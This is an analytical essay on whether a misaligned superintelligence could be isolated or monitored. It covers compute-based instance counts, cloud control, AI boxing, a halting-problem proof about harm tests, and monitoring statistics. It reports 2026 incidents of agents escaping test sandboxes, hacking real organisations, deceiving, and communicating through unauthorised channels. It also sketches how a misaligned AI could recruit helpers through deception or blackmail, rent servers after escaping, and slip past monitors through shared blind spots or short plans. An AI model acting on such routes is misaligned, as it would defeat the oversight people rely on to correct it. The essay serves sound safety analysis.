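Epoch AI took 35 tokens a second as the slowest service that users will accept. With 25,000 tokens of context per instance, the Blackwell chips could produce 6 billion tokens a second, enough for about 171 million instances at that speed. No single developer has all those chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) put OpenAI's share of the world's working AI computing power at 10 to 15 percent. About half of the computing power OpenAI used in 2025 went to serving its products, according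 to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). A developer that had a tenth of the Blackwell chips and used half of them to run models could run about 8.6 million instances.

Speed is harder to estimate. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* found that GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model in the autumn of 2025, typically needed between 100,000 and 1 million tokens for a software task that takes a person an hour. An instance writing 35 tokens a second produces 126,000 tokens an hour, so its speed ranges from slightly faster than a person's to about an eighth of a person's. At the slow end, 8.6 million instances running nonstop would do the work of about 4.5 million full-time employees. Each row below changes only one assumption.

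| Change | Instances | Equivalent full-time workers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.6 million | 4.5 million |
| Each instance keeps 128,000 tokens in view | 0.7 million | 0.4 million |
| Each instance keeps 8,000 tokens in view | 29 million | 15 million |
| Instances run 40 hours a week | 8.6 million | 1.1 million |
| An hour of human work takes 100,000 tokens | 8.6 million | 45 million |
| An hour of human work takes 30,000 tokens | 8.6 million | 151 million |
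| The developer runs models on every Blackwell chip | 171 million | 91 million |

The figure of 30,000 tokens is based on counting a model's tokens as equal to human thoughts, which Epoch AI estimates at 380 words a minute. That assumption favors the model, and it accounts for most of the spread in Epoch AI's 2025 estimate for OpenAI, which was 7 million digital workers with a 90 percent confidence interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. Nobody knows how many tokens a superintelligence would need to do an hour of human work. It might need very few, or it might be so large that each token took many more chips.

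Running each instance faster doesn't raise the total. At 70 tokens a second, the same chips run half as many instances, each doing twice as much. In practice the total would fall somewhat, because each rack serves fewer users at higher speeds.

All of this counts workers only on tasks that the model can do. An earlier estimate, in Holden Karnofsky's 2022 Cold Takes essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, avoided that limitation by assuming a model that could do any job a person can do at a computer. Karnofsky supposed that such a model would arrive around 2036, take 10³⁰ arithmetic operations to train, and need 10¹⁴ operations a second to run. The computing power used for training could then run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years. Alternatively, it could run several hundred million copies for a year each, a number equal to 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age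 population. He argued that a population of that size could defeat humanity even if none of its members was cleverer than a person.

Hardware is approaching Karnofsky's numbers about a decade early, although the models are not the kind he had in mind. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, used forecasts of memory-chip shipments from 2025 through 2027 to estimate how many agents could run at once. The memory could support 33 to 171 million agents on today's most capable models, according to Epoch AI's list of its reports, *Economic impact of AI*. Running nonstop, these agents would work as many hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees. With a cheap Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, the same hardware could run 1.9 billion agents and match the hours of 8 billion workers. These totals cover every company's chips, while Karnofsky's covered one developer's,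 and slow data center construction could delay the growth in agents.

Capacity has grown so fast that a figure for any one year is soon out of date. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. At that pace, the 4.5 million workers in the table would become about 95 million after two years if the developer kept its share of the chips.

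In September 2026, Anthropic provided a real example of many AI instances working on one job. Bassi (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System* that Anthropic's researchers set around 950 agents to search a massive DNA database. The search took 21 hours, which makes nearly 20,000 agent-hours, or about ten years of full-time work if an agent-hour is worth a person's hour. According to Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), the agents found an enzyme system "with only high-level direction from our scientists". The system resembles CRISPR, the bacterial machinery behind modern gene editing, but nobody yet knew what it does.

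How much of this the agents did alone is in dispute. In *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, Hunt (2026) quoted Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen. He called the result "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude, and he suspected that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. His objection is about who had the idea and doesn't affect the evidence that one company can put hundreds of instances on a single problem for a day.

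A DNA database is unusually easy to divide, though, because each agent can search its own part without waiting for the rest. When some steps must follow others, adding instances soon stops helping. If a tenth of a project must be done in sequence, 950 agents finish it about ten times faster than one agent would, and a million agents are hardly any faster. A plan to take over the world would surely include some sequential steps.

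### Speed

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expects powerful AI to run as millions of instances working at 10 to 100 times human speed. At ten times human speed, an agent that nobody checks from 6 p.m. to 9 a.m. does 150 hours of human work, almost four weeks' worth for a full-time employee. A misaligned system could use such gaps to finish something harmful before anyone checked.

Leading models were well short of this in May 2026, when Epoch AI found them writing about 30 to 60 tokens a second. That is four to seven times its estimate of human thinking speed, but a model loses much of this advantage if it needs far more tokens than a person needs thoughts. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei concedes, as MIRI does, that the physical world may slow a fast system down, and he thinks slow software might too. Speed therefore helps most with work done entirely on computers,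 such as breaking into a network or copying files out of it.

### Contact and permissions

OpenAI alone serves around one billion people, by Epoch AI's count. A misaligned system could use its contact with users to find helpers. Karnofsky suggests it might win human allies through deception, blackmail or honest offers of better treatment later, and have them rent servers and buy property in their own names. It wouldn't have to be especially persuasive, because if one user in a million would agree to run an odd errand for a chatbot, a billion users would include a thousand such people. Its conversations with users would help it identify them.

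The instances talking to a billion people would have difficulty recruiting helpers together, because they don't automatically share what they learn. Each one sees only its own customer's messages, and the provider's software normally keeps customers apart. To act on a list of promising helpers, the instances would need a channel between accounts, perhaps email addresses of their own, as Karnofsky proposes, or a flaw in the provider's systems. They might also coordinate without communicating, since identical weights tend to produce similar behavior in similar situations, but that would be much clumsier.

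A misaligned agent with the right permissions would not need helpers or have to break in. Companies have been granting agents these permissions quickly. Downing (2026) reported in *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* that agents accounted for 7.3 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, compared with 1.4 trillion for people. The ratio exaggerates how much agents do, because most of their tokens come from rereading text.

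Token counts also don't measure what agents are allowed to access, which matters more for the argument about containment than how many agents there are. The *2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), by Ozisik, Casper, Kolt and colleagues, cataloged 30 leading agents from public information and found the field inconsistently documented. Estimates of how many agents hold a bank login or an administrator's password are therefore very poor, although there are fairly good estimates of how many agents the world's chips could run.

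### Would a developer really sell it widely?

Companies have a financial incentive to release AI widely. Li and Bye calculated that if only a fifth of the computing power in their forecast served paying customers at current prices, it would bring in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year. Companies that have bought hardware on that scale need revenue to pay for it.

A shortage of chips could prevent a superintelligence from being widely released. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to supply them was growing 3.4-fold. It expected the largest models to become more expensive and everyday users to move to smaller ones, with the largest perhaps reserved for the most valuable work. Anthropic had already reduced customers' quotas at peak hours. If a superintelligence needed a great many chips to run, its developer might sell it to only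 a few hundred large customers, or to none, because it could earn more by using the system for its own research. Premise 3 could then fail for commercial reasons alone. But those few hundred customers would still include banks, power companies and governments, so even a narrow release could give the superintelligence most of the dangerous permissions.

### What cloud providers can control

Because the provider keeps the weights, it can log each request, check who sent it, change the model overnight and cut off any user's access. Supporters of cloud deployment regard this control as its main safety advantage.

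Few companies would have to cooperate. Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little hardware and rent most of what they use from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle, CoreWeave and others. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that 72 percent of the computing power shipped since 2022 had gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. The US government could therefore reach most of it.

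Computing power is only partly concentrated. The five developers with the most computing power together used less than half of the world's supply at the end of 2025, and smaller AI companies, open-weight models and uses such as recommending videos probably took much of the rest. Control of one developer's model may also be spread across several firms. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers on computers that OpenAI doesn't operate, so an order to stop every instance would have to reach Microsoft as well. Epoch AI thinks this arrangement could add about a quarter to the computing power behind OpenAI's models.

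Researchers have proposed regulating AI through cloud companies. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), Egan and Heim proposed that these companies identify customers who rent very large amounts of computing power, much as banks identify people who open accounts. In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues added that cloud companies could keep records for regulators, verify what customers do, and enforce rules by withdrawing service.

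The US Commerce Department proposed something similar in January 2024. Its rule would have required American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and report any who were training a large AI model that could help with malicious cyber activity. The reporting duty came from an executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025, and the department had not issued a final rule by the middle of that year.

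Checking cloud customers' identities would do little to stop a misaligned model that is already running for honest customers, because the model doesn't need its own account. The checks would become useful if the model copied its weights out and needed somewhere else to run. Karnofsky points out that people can rent time on Amazon's servers without showing up in person, so an AI could pose as a customer. An identity check would make that harder, but a human ally with a real passport would still pass.

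A threshold set for large training runs would probably also miss an escaped copy. By Epoch AI's figures, the weights of Kimi K2.6 take up about 500 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of three of the 72 chips in a rack, and renting three chips is an ordinary purchase. To run millions of instances, an escaped system would have to rent enough chips to attract attention, so rules of this kind are better at limiting the number of copies than at preventing the system from running at all.

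### Internal use, cloud access and open weights

A developer can keep a model for its own staff, sell access to it, or publish the weights.

| | Internal use only | Cloud access | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the weights | The developer and any cloud company running the model for it | The same | Anyone who downloads them |
| Who can watch it | The developer | The developer, and each customer for its own instances | Whoever runs the copy |
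| Whom it can reach | The developer's staff | Up to a billion users | Users of any product built on it |
| What it can get into | The developer's code and research machines | Those, and customers' accounts | Whatever each user allows |
| Who can cut it off | The developer or the cloud company | The same | Each operator, for its own copies only |

A model is hardest to control when its weights are open, because the developer cannot take back a file that thousands of strangers hold. But open weights also let outside researchers examine the model directly, and the copies gradually diverge as users retrain them for their own purposes. It would be harder for these copies to conspire than for a single provider's instances.

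Even if the best models run only in the cloud, models that anyone can download may soon match their abilities. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the best open-weight model six to seven months behind the best closed ones at cyber tasks. Bogaart and colleagues reported that this model, GLM-5.3, built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each, by studying security fixes that had not yet reached users. If the gap stayed that small, then even if the first superintelligence was handled carefully in the cloud, a comparable one would be available to download about half a year later.

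Internal use is probably the safest option in the table for most of today's risks, but it offers less protection against a system that is already very capable inside its developer. OpenAI devoted about half of its computing power to research and training in 2025, so a model that never had a customer could still use as much hardware as one that served a billion people. An internal model's permissions could also be more dangerous, because staff use agents to work on the code that trains the next model. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the value of OpenAI researchers' coding-agent use had recently been doubling about every month. A misaligned agent working on that training code might be able to influence its successor's goals, which no customer's agent could do.

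Karnofsky went further and argued that restricting AI to a small part of the world's computing power could in many ways be more dangerous. A single system that broke out would find plenty of servers to rent and few rivals for them. He described this, in Carl Shulman's phrase, as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". The argument assumes that the system can break out and that nobody notices it renting servers. It also overlooks that people can watch each system more closely when there are only a few.

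How much danger public access adds depends on how capable the system is. A system roughly as able as a skilled person would get most of its power from having many copies of itself, allies and other people's passwords, and wide deployment would supply all three. A superintelligence as capable as MIRI imagines could probably get these for itself, so public access would mainly save it time. That time could still be decisive if people were close to discovering that it was misaligned.

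Wide deployment also helps the people trying to contain such a system, because customers and outside testers find problems that a developer missed or kept quiet about. Gray Swan could compare cheating rates across companies only because those companies sell access to their models. So far, the most capable cloud models have done the public little measurable harm, at least in cybersecurity, where people worried most. Polls in June and September 2026 found no detectable increase in the share of US adults who had experienced a cyber incident since the launch of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, according to Epoch AI. However, a poll of ordinary adults would not detect a rare attack on a power grid or a system that was waiting for a better moment to act.

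## Could it be isolated or given only narrow permissions?

Premise 4 is that people cannot reliably isolate or monitor a misaligned superintelligence. Isolation is more promising than monitoring, because a fully isolated system would do little harm even if nobody knew what it was planning.

The oldest proposal is to keep the AI in a "box". Its developer runs it on computers with no network connection, perhaps inside a metal cage that blocks radio signals, and lets only a few trained and suspicious gatekeepers talk to it. Stricter versions limit what it can tell them. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) mentions a suggestion by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy that the AI should answer only yes or no. Each answer carries one bit of information, so operators could use twenty answers to choose one of about a million (2²⁰) plans that people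 had written. The AI couldn't add a plan to the list, but it could steer the operators to the worst one on it.

### Alice

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI isolated enough to be safe would be useless. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they imagine an AI that may talk to only one person, named Alice. Her employers hope that the AI will invent new technology and pass it on through her. If no human could have invented it, Alice will almost certainly have to do things she doesn't fully understand. She orders the parts, mixes the chemicals and runs the machines because the AI told her to. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the AI is then acting on the physical world through Alice.

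People often take the danger to be that the AI would talk Alice into releasing it. Yudkowsky and Soares think a clever enough AI probably could. Yudkowsky once made a bet that he could play a boxed AI in a private chat and persuade the person playing the gatekeeper to let him out. The gatekeeper would owe him $20 if he succeeded, and he would owe nothing if he failed. He won, and says he used no trick such as offering $21. This is weak evidence about how trained staff with a great deal to lose would behave, though a superintelligence would presumably be more persuasive than a human.

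The Alice example doesn't depend on any of this. Alice breaks no rules and does exactly the job her employers gave her. More suspicious gatekeepers would therefore not solve the problem unless they refused to act on anything the AI told them.

The argument depends on Alice being unable to check what she receives. Yudkowsky and Soares compare checking a superintelligence's invention to working out what an alien machine does when the aliens have a strong incentive to trick you. The comparison suits some inventions much better than others.

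### Answers that people can check

For some problems, checking an answer is far easier than finding it. Anyone who asks an AI for the two prime factors of a very large number can check the answer by multiplying them, whether or not the AI is honest.

Mathematical proofs can work in the same way. A mathematician writes a statement in a formal language such as Lean, the AI supplies a proof, and a small program checks that every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. A hostile AI could refuse to supply a proof, but it could not get a false theorem accepted unless the checking program had a bug. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the company's newest model formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours.

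A boxed superintelligence that produced only checked proofs would be very useful, and nobody would have to carry out instructions they didn't understand. This is a counterexample to the claim that an AI stops being safe as soon as people get any use out of it. But someone must still make sure that the formal statement means what everyone thinks it means. The superintelligence might also find a bug in the checker that no human had noticed, which is a good reason to keep the checker short and to run several written by different people. Even a true theorem can be dangerous, for instance if it shows how to break the encryption banks use.

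Checking is usually harder outside mathematics. Engineers can prove that software meets its specification, but the proof doesn't rule out harmful behavior that they forgot to prohibit. A trial can show that a drug shrinks tumors, yet miss a harm that appears twenty years later. Nobody can check a strategy for running a country before someone follows it. The benefits that Yudkowsky and Soares mention, such as curing cancer and revolutionizing engineering, depend on answers that are relatively hard to check. Their dilemma therefore applies to much of what companies hope to sell, but a cautious society could still gain a lot from a superintelligence by asking only for answers it knew how to check.

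Like Vinge, Yudkowsky and Soares expect a more reckless competitor to overtake any company that kept its AI this tightly constrained. That may be true, but it is a reason to doubt that people would use a box, not that it could work.

### Why no test for harm can be perfect

Checking every answer is slow, so it would be convenient to test the AI itself while it was in the box and release it if it passed. Yampolskiy thought that people should never let an AI out. Alfonseca and colleagues used the theory of computation to prove that no such test can give the right answer for every program.

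Their proof relies on the halting problem. Some programs finish, such as one that counts to ten and stops. Others run forever, such as one that keeps adding 1 to a number. Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can take any program with any input and always work out, in a finite time, whether it will eventually halt. Alfonseca and colleagues show that a perfect test for harm would be such a procedure:

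1. Suppose that a perfect test exists, and call it Harm. Given any program *R* and any input *D*, it always finishes, and it returns "true" exactly when running *R* on *D* would harm people.
2. Take any program *T* and any input *I*. Running *T* on *I* harms nobody, because the computation has no contact with the outside world.
3. Write a new program, HaltHarm, with two instructions. It runs *T* on *I*, and when that has finished, it does something that harms people.
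4. If *T* halts, HaltHarm goes on to its second instruction and harms people. If *T* runs forever, HaltHarm never gets that far. So HaltHarm is harmful exactly when *T* halts.
5. Apply the perfect test to HaltHarm, without running it. The result reveals whether *T* halts:

Harm(HaltHarm, (*T*, *I*)) = true if and only if *T* halts on *I*.

6. Since *T* and *I* could be anything, the test would solve the halting problem for every program. Turing proved that this is impossible, so there is no perfect test.

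To apply this to a superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that it can run any program that a general-purpose computer can run, that its input is as complex as the state of the world, and that at least one of its possible actions harms people. They define containment as letting the system act when it would do no harm and stopping it otherwise. Under that definition, no procedure can contain every possible superintelligence. Rice's theorem, a related result, implies that no general test can identify which programs are superintelligent.

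The paper's title is much stronger than its theorem. The theorem is about all programs taken together, but a particular program may be easy to prove harmless, such as one that prints the number 7 and stops. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that engineers already prove properties of restricted kinds of software, including programs that schedule trains. They answer that such restrictions would not work for a superintelligence, because people would want it to work on epidemics, poverty and climate change, which need unrestricted programs and inputs. This answer is close to Yudkowsky and Soares's dilemma, and checked proofs are an exception to both.

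The theorem also rules out only tests that allow every harmless combination of program and input and block every harmful one. A test could still block every harmful combination if it also blocked some harmless ones. For example, it could spend an hour looking for a proof that a program is safe, allow the program if it found one, and block it otherwise. This test would always finish, and if its rules of proof were sound and its description of the world was accurate, it would never let a harmful program through, although it would block many harmless ones.

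Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that people would have to accept some rate of error, perhaps an extremely small one, in judging whether a machine is harmful. A test could make all of its errors by refusing harmless machines, but then hardly anything useful might pass. Because people can tell so little from a model's weights about how it will act, such a test would probably block every large language model at present.

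The theorem concerns idealized machines with unlimited memory, so one could object that it doesn't apply to real computers. A real computer with *n* bits of memory has at most 2ⁿ states, so in principle one could tell whether a program halts by running it until it stops or a state repeats. But 300 bits already allow more states than there are atoms in the observable universe, so this method is impractical.

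A better objection is that the proof's second step assumes that a computation cut off from the world harms nobody. The theorem therefore cannot show that isolation fails, only that people cannot always predict what would happen if they ended it.

The theorem applies equally to ordinary software. Alfonseca and colleagues point out that nobody can prove that opening a phone app won't set off a nuclear war, yet people use their phones every day without disaster. They say it isn't obvious that the same practical confidence would extend to a superintelligence. Unlike a phone app, a misaligned superintelligence might deliberately look for cases where a test goes wrong. That is a serious worry, but it comes from assumptions about the system's goals and abilities, and the theorem does not strengthen it.

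### Tools limited to one task

The theorem assumes that the AI has at least one harmful action available, so another approach is to take the harmful actions away. Security engineers follow the rule of least privilege, which gives each program only the access its job requires. An agent that files invoices might be able to read one folder and write to one table, with no access to email, the internet or payments. If those limits hold, the agent can still file invoices wrongly, but it can't empty a bank account. A cloud provider could offer a powerful model under such limits, and each customer could tighten them further.

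These limits are also software, however, and software has flaws. Yudkowsky and Soares cite a 2024 paper that found 20 vulnerabilities in 11 frameworks for connecting language models to other programs. Nineteen of the vulnerabilities would have let an attacker run code remotely.

Models have since become far better at finding such flaws. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that its GPT-6 Astra model could, with the right tools and access, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. A superintelligence would presumably be better still. Engineers can use the same ability to find and repair flaws in their own restrictions first, but if they miss even one that matters, the system could use it to escape.

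A permission may also allow much more than the person granting it intended. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a cybersecurity exercise that the UK's AI Security Institute ran 122 times on seven models in July 2026. The institute gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools, but in 10 runs agents used it for unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organizations. They did not need to break out of the sandbox (the closed environment in which the test ran) to do this, and none of them tried to.

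AISI found no evidence of real harm and says its own choices partly explain what happened. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and some had received faulty instructions that made the exercise look impossible to solve within the rules. Other agents went beyond the rules even though they had everything they needed to solve it. AISI concluded that containment shouldn't depend on a model choosing to stay within its limits, and began building much finer controls on what its agents can reach.

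A superintelligence with finely controlled permissions would be safer than one with a general internet connection, but would earn less. A customer who wants an agent to run a company cannot limit it to one folder. Even narrow permissions add up across many instances, since one copy may be reading a firm's mail while another pays its bills. If the two found a way to communicate, they could do things together that neither had permission to do alone.

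### Limits before release

A developer can also restrict who uses a model, or decide not to release it. Anthropic at first withheld its Claude Mythos model from the public. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Mythos*, wrote that no developer had done this since OpenAI withheld GPT-2, an early language model that turned out to be harmless. Mythos posed a more specific danger, since a public release would have let anyone with a credit card find unknown flaws in nearly all the world's software.

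By November 2026, Anthropic was offering one underlying model in two versions. Anyone could use Claude Fable 5.2, which had strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organizations had to apply to use Claude Mythos 5.2 for beneficial work in those fields.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in stages, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). A limited set of organizations got it first, and paying customers were due to follow within days. OpenAI reserved the model's most advanced cybersecurity abilities for a small group of testers. It had delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks to strengthen its protections.

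Choosing customers carefully mainly protects against people who would misuse a model. Like the identity checks proposed for cloud customers, it does little about a misaligned model. Releasing a model in stages helps more, because a fault may show up among a hundred customers before the model reaches a billion. A model that waited until the last stage to misbehave would defeat this precaution.

In September 2026, OpenAI canceled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*, Ray (2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond its given task without checking back. In *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, Kanchwala reports that the model did worse than its predecessor at staying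 within its authorized scope and at reporting what it had done.

This is good evidence against the view that companies will release whatever they can sell. OpenAI gave up a major product within weeks of its launch because of the model's own conduct rather than misuse by customers. But it was already selling GPT-6 Astra, so it lost only an upgrade and could wait for the next one. The decision also depended on tests that caught the problem. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that a model may pass its tests without any observed failure and still be unreliable in other settings. A superintelligence that behaved well until its release might give its developer no reason to hold it back.

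Withholding a model also leaves it on the developer's computers, where staff may keep using and testing it. Events earlier in the summer had shown why safety inside the company matters, and Jain said that OpenAI wants development to be safe there as well as after release.

### What happened in the 2026 tests

During 2026, agents from several developers left test environments and reached outside systems. In the best-known case, the activity at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, lasted from July 9 to July 13, according to Forlini's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026). OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) called the incident a "warning shot" and attributed most of it to a research model that the company used only internally. Restrictions on release therefore could not have prevented it. OpenAI also found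 that agents had communicated through channels it hadn't authorized, so the worry that narrowly restricted instances could combine their access is no longer hypothetical.

Other developers reported similar cases. Anthropic reviewed its own records and found that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the systems of three organizations, as it described in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Meta disclosed that its models had also hacked real systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

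In one of Anthropic's cases, the model continued after recognizing that its target was real. In another, an internal research model stopped once it reached that conclusion. That intrusion ended because of the model's own choice, which AISI says containment should not depend on. IntelliNews' *Anthropic says Claude AI models breached three companies during cyber tests* adds that two of the three organizations hadn't noticed anything.

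The developers reply that they had reduced safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. Anthropic said the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the behavior. OpenAI said much the same about the Hugging Face incident, based on tests it ran afterward. CyberScoop quotes OpenAI's finding that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold when it runs with ChatGPT's normal software and instructions.

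That is a fair reply for someone worried about using ChatGPT at work, but a hundredfold reduction matters less at the scale of a cloud service. For illustration, if the reduction cut such attempts from one task in 10,000 to one in a million, a service handling 100 million tasks a day would still see 100 attempts daily. The reply also doesn't explain away the failure of isolation at OpenAI, which had set up controls specifically to keep the models off the internet. A superintelligence would spend its first weeks in a developer's test environment, possibly with its safeguards reduced for the same reason.

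Researchers disagreed about what the incidents meant. In *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*, Stokel-Walker quotes Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute: "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." She thinks talk of AI going rogue hides the human decisions that made the incidents possible. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organization Apollo Research, finds it more significant that agents from several developers took unauthorized routes whenever these looked useful. He says the companies still can't prevent this, even though they have billions of dollars' worth of reasons to do so.

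The two views are compatible. The choice between them matters more for premise 2 than for isolation, because isolation has to work whether the system is following its instructions too eagerly or pursuing a goal of its own.

Newer models behaved better in controlled tests. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was less likely to escape from sandboxes, as Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*. OpenAI built a test modeled on the Hugging Face incident and ran it without the usual safeguards. Its older GPT-5.6 Sol model went after forbidden targets in 56 percent of runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in none.

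These results are encouraging about the models' behavior but provide little evidence about the strength of their containment. Anthropic measured a lower tendency to escape in Mythos 5.2, but it also reported that the model had become better at finding software flaws. The better behavior counts against premise 2, that the system will be misaligned. Premise 4 concerns a system that would escape if it could, and there the 2026 record mostly supports the pessimists, because software restrictions failed against models far weaker than a superintelligence. A physically isolated machine that returned only checkable answers would be much harder to escape from, but a company that ran its best model that way would have very little to sell through the cloud.

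## Could its operators monitor it well enough?

Even if operators can't isolate a superintelligence, they may still catch it misbehaving. Premise 4 therefore holds only if both isolation and monitoring fail, and a cloud provider is in a very good position to monitor.

Every request and every reply passes through the provider's computers, which can record both, and other models can check those records around the clock. The leading models write out much of their reasoning before they act, and the provider can read that too. It can also inspect, at least in part, the numbers inside the model as it computes. No human conspirator has had to work under this much monitoring. A misaligned superintelligence would have to hide its aims from all of it at once, in millions of instances, for as long as its plan took. People who raise this objection don't need any of these methods to be perfect, because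 it would be enough for one method to catch the model once.

### What the provider can see

AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell, from an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. Actions are the most solid evidence. If an agent sends a payment or deletes a file, the record shows it, whatever the agent's reasons were. But operators may see the record too late, and most steps of a harmful plan look like ordinary work, such as renting a server, which is nearly always harmless.

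The provider can compare what all the instances are doing, which no single instance can do. The customer knows what its agent is supposed to do, and may notice a strange payment that the provider would not recognize as strange. But privacy limits what the provider can monitor. A hospital may not want outsiders reading its files, and a provider that has promised not to keep records can't go back and search past activity.

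People can't read a billion conversations, so providers use AI for most of the checking. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), developers typically have one leading model review another's actions and the text in which it plans them. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* points out that oversight also includes auditing a model before release and investigating after something goes wrong. Investigators can take their time, which helps after an ordinary accident but not after a fatal one.

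### A billion requests a day

As an illustration, suppose that a provider handles a billion requests a day, and that the model does something dangerous in 100 of them. A monitor catches 99 percent of the dangerous cases and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the harmless ones. Each day it produces

0.99 × 100 = 99 true alarms

0.001 × 999,999,900 ≈ 1,000,000 false alarms.

The monitor is right about 99.9 percent of the time, yet only about one alarm in 10,000 is real. If a person needs five minutes to check each alarm, the provider needs more than 10,000 full-time reviewers, and each will see a real case about once every 105 working days. People who find nothing for months tend to stop looking carefully. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in ten million.

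These numbers favor the argument. The trouble comes from how rare the dangerous cases are, so catching the last 1 percent of them would hardly help. A second check on the flagged requests would help much more. If it had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent of the first monitor's, it would leave 98 true alarms and 1,000 false ones, which about a dozen people could review in a day.

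Misalignment is also easier to detect than misuse by customers in one respect. Each misuse is a separate case, but all the instances share any flaw in the weights, so operators can learn that something is wrong with the model without catching all 100 dangerous acts. If they had no second check and reviewed a random 1 percent of the alarms, they would have a 63 percent chance of looking at a real one on any given day and a 99.9 percent chance within a week. This helps if the early dangerous acts are small, but not if the first is also the decisive one. It also assumes that the reviewer recognizes the real alarm and that the developer doesn't explain it away, as Yudkowsky and Soares say developers have already done.

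### Plans with many steps

Taking over the world would presumably require many steps, and each gives the monitor another chance. For a second illustration, take a plan of 20 steps and a monitor with an independent 10 percent chance of catching each. The plan goes unseen only if every step does:

(1 − 0.1)²⁰ = 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12.

A monitor that misses nine steps out of ten would therefore catch the plan 88 percent of the time. The table gives the chance of missing every step for plans of other lengths and monitors with other miss rates.

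| Chance of catching each step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 82% | 61% |
| 5% | 77% | 36% | 8% |
| 10% | 59% | 12% | 0.5% |
| 20% | 33% | 1% | 0.001% |

This partly answers the argument. A mediocre monitor can be good enough to catch a long plan, so a system trying to avoid detection would have to keep its plans short or leave many of its goals unmet.

The calculation depends heavily on the word "independent", however. The same system takes all 20 steps for the same purpose, and the same monitor checks them, so the monitor may well miss them all for the same reason. If they share one blind spot (a kind of activity that the monitor never recognizes), the protection disappears, and the twentieth step is as safe for the system as the first. Write *s* for the probability of such a blind spot. The plan then goes unseen with probability

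*s* + (1 − *s*) × 0.9²⁰.

If *s* is 30 percent, this comes to about 39 percent, and extra steps cannot bring it below 30 percent. Operators therefore gain more from using several monitors that fail in different ways than from running one monitor more often.

An alarm at the last step may also leave operators no time to respond, and in the 20-step example the monitor has only a 65 percent chance of flagging any of the first ten steps. Operators must also pick out the real alarm from the day's million false ones.

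### Can a weaker checker judge a stronger system?

A superintelligence would be far more capable than any human reviewer, and probably more capable than the older models its operators know best. This matters less than it might seem, because checking work is often easier than producing it. For example, a formal proof is easier to check than to write, and someone who could never beat Stockfish can still recognize its checkmate.

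An extreme case came from mathematics in November 2026, when Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic then used Claude to cut the proof from 17.4 million lines of Lean to 76,000. Hardly anyone could read the longer version carefully in a working lifetime, but Lean's checking program can verify both. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* page reports that language models are making it feasible to verify ordinary software in a similar way on a much larger scale.

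Monitors can also check whether the system was allowed to do something, which is easier than judging the quality of its work. A fairly weak model can notice that an agent assigned to file invoices has opened the payroll records, even if it doesn't understand the agent's work. Weak checkers are most effective when the rules are clear and breaking them leaves a visible trace.

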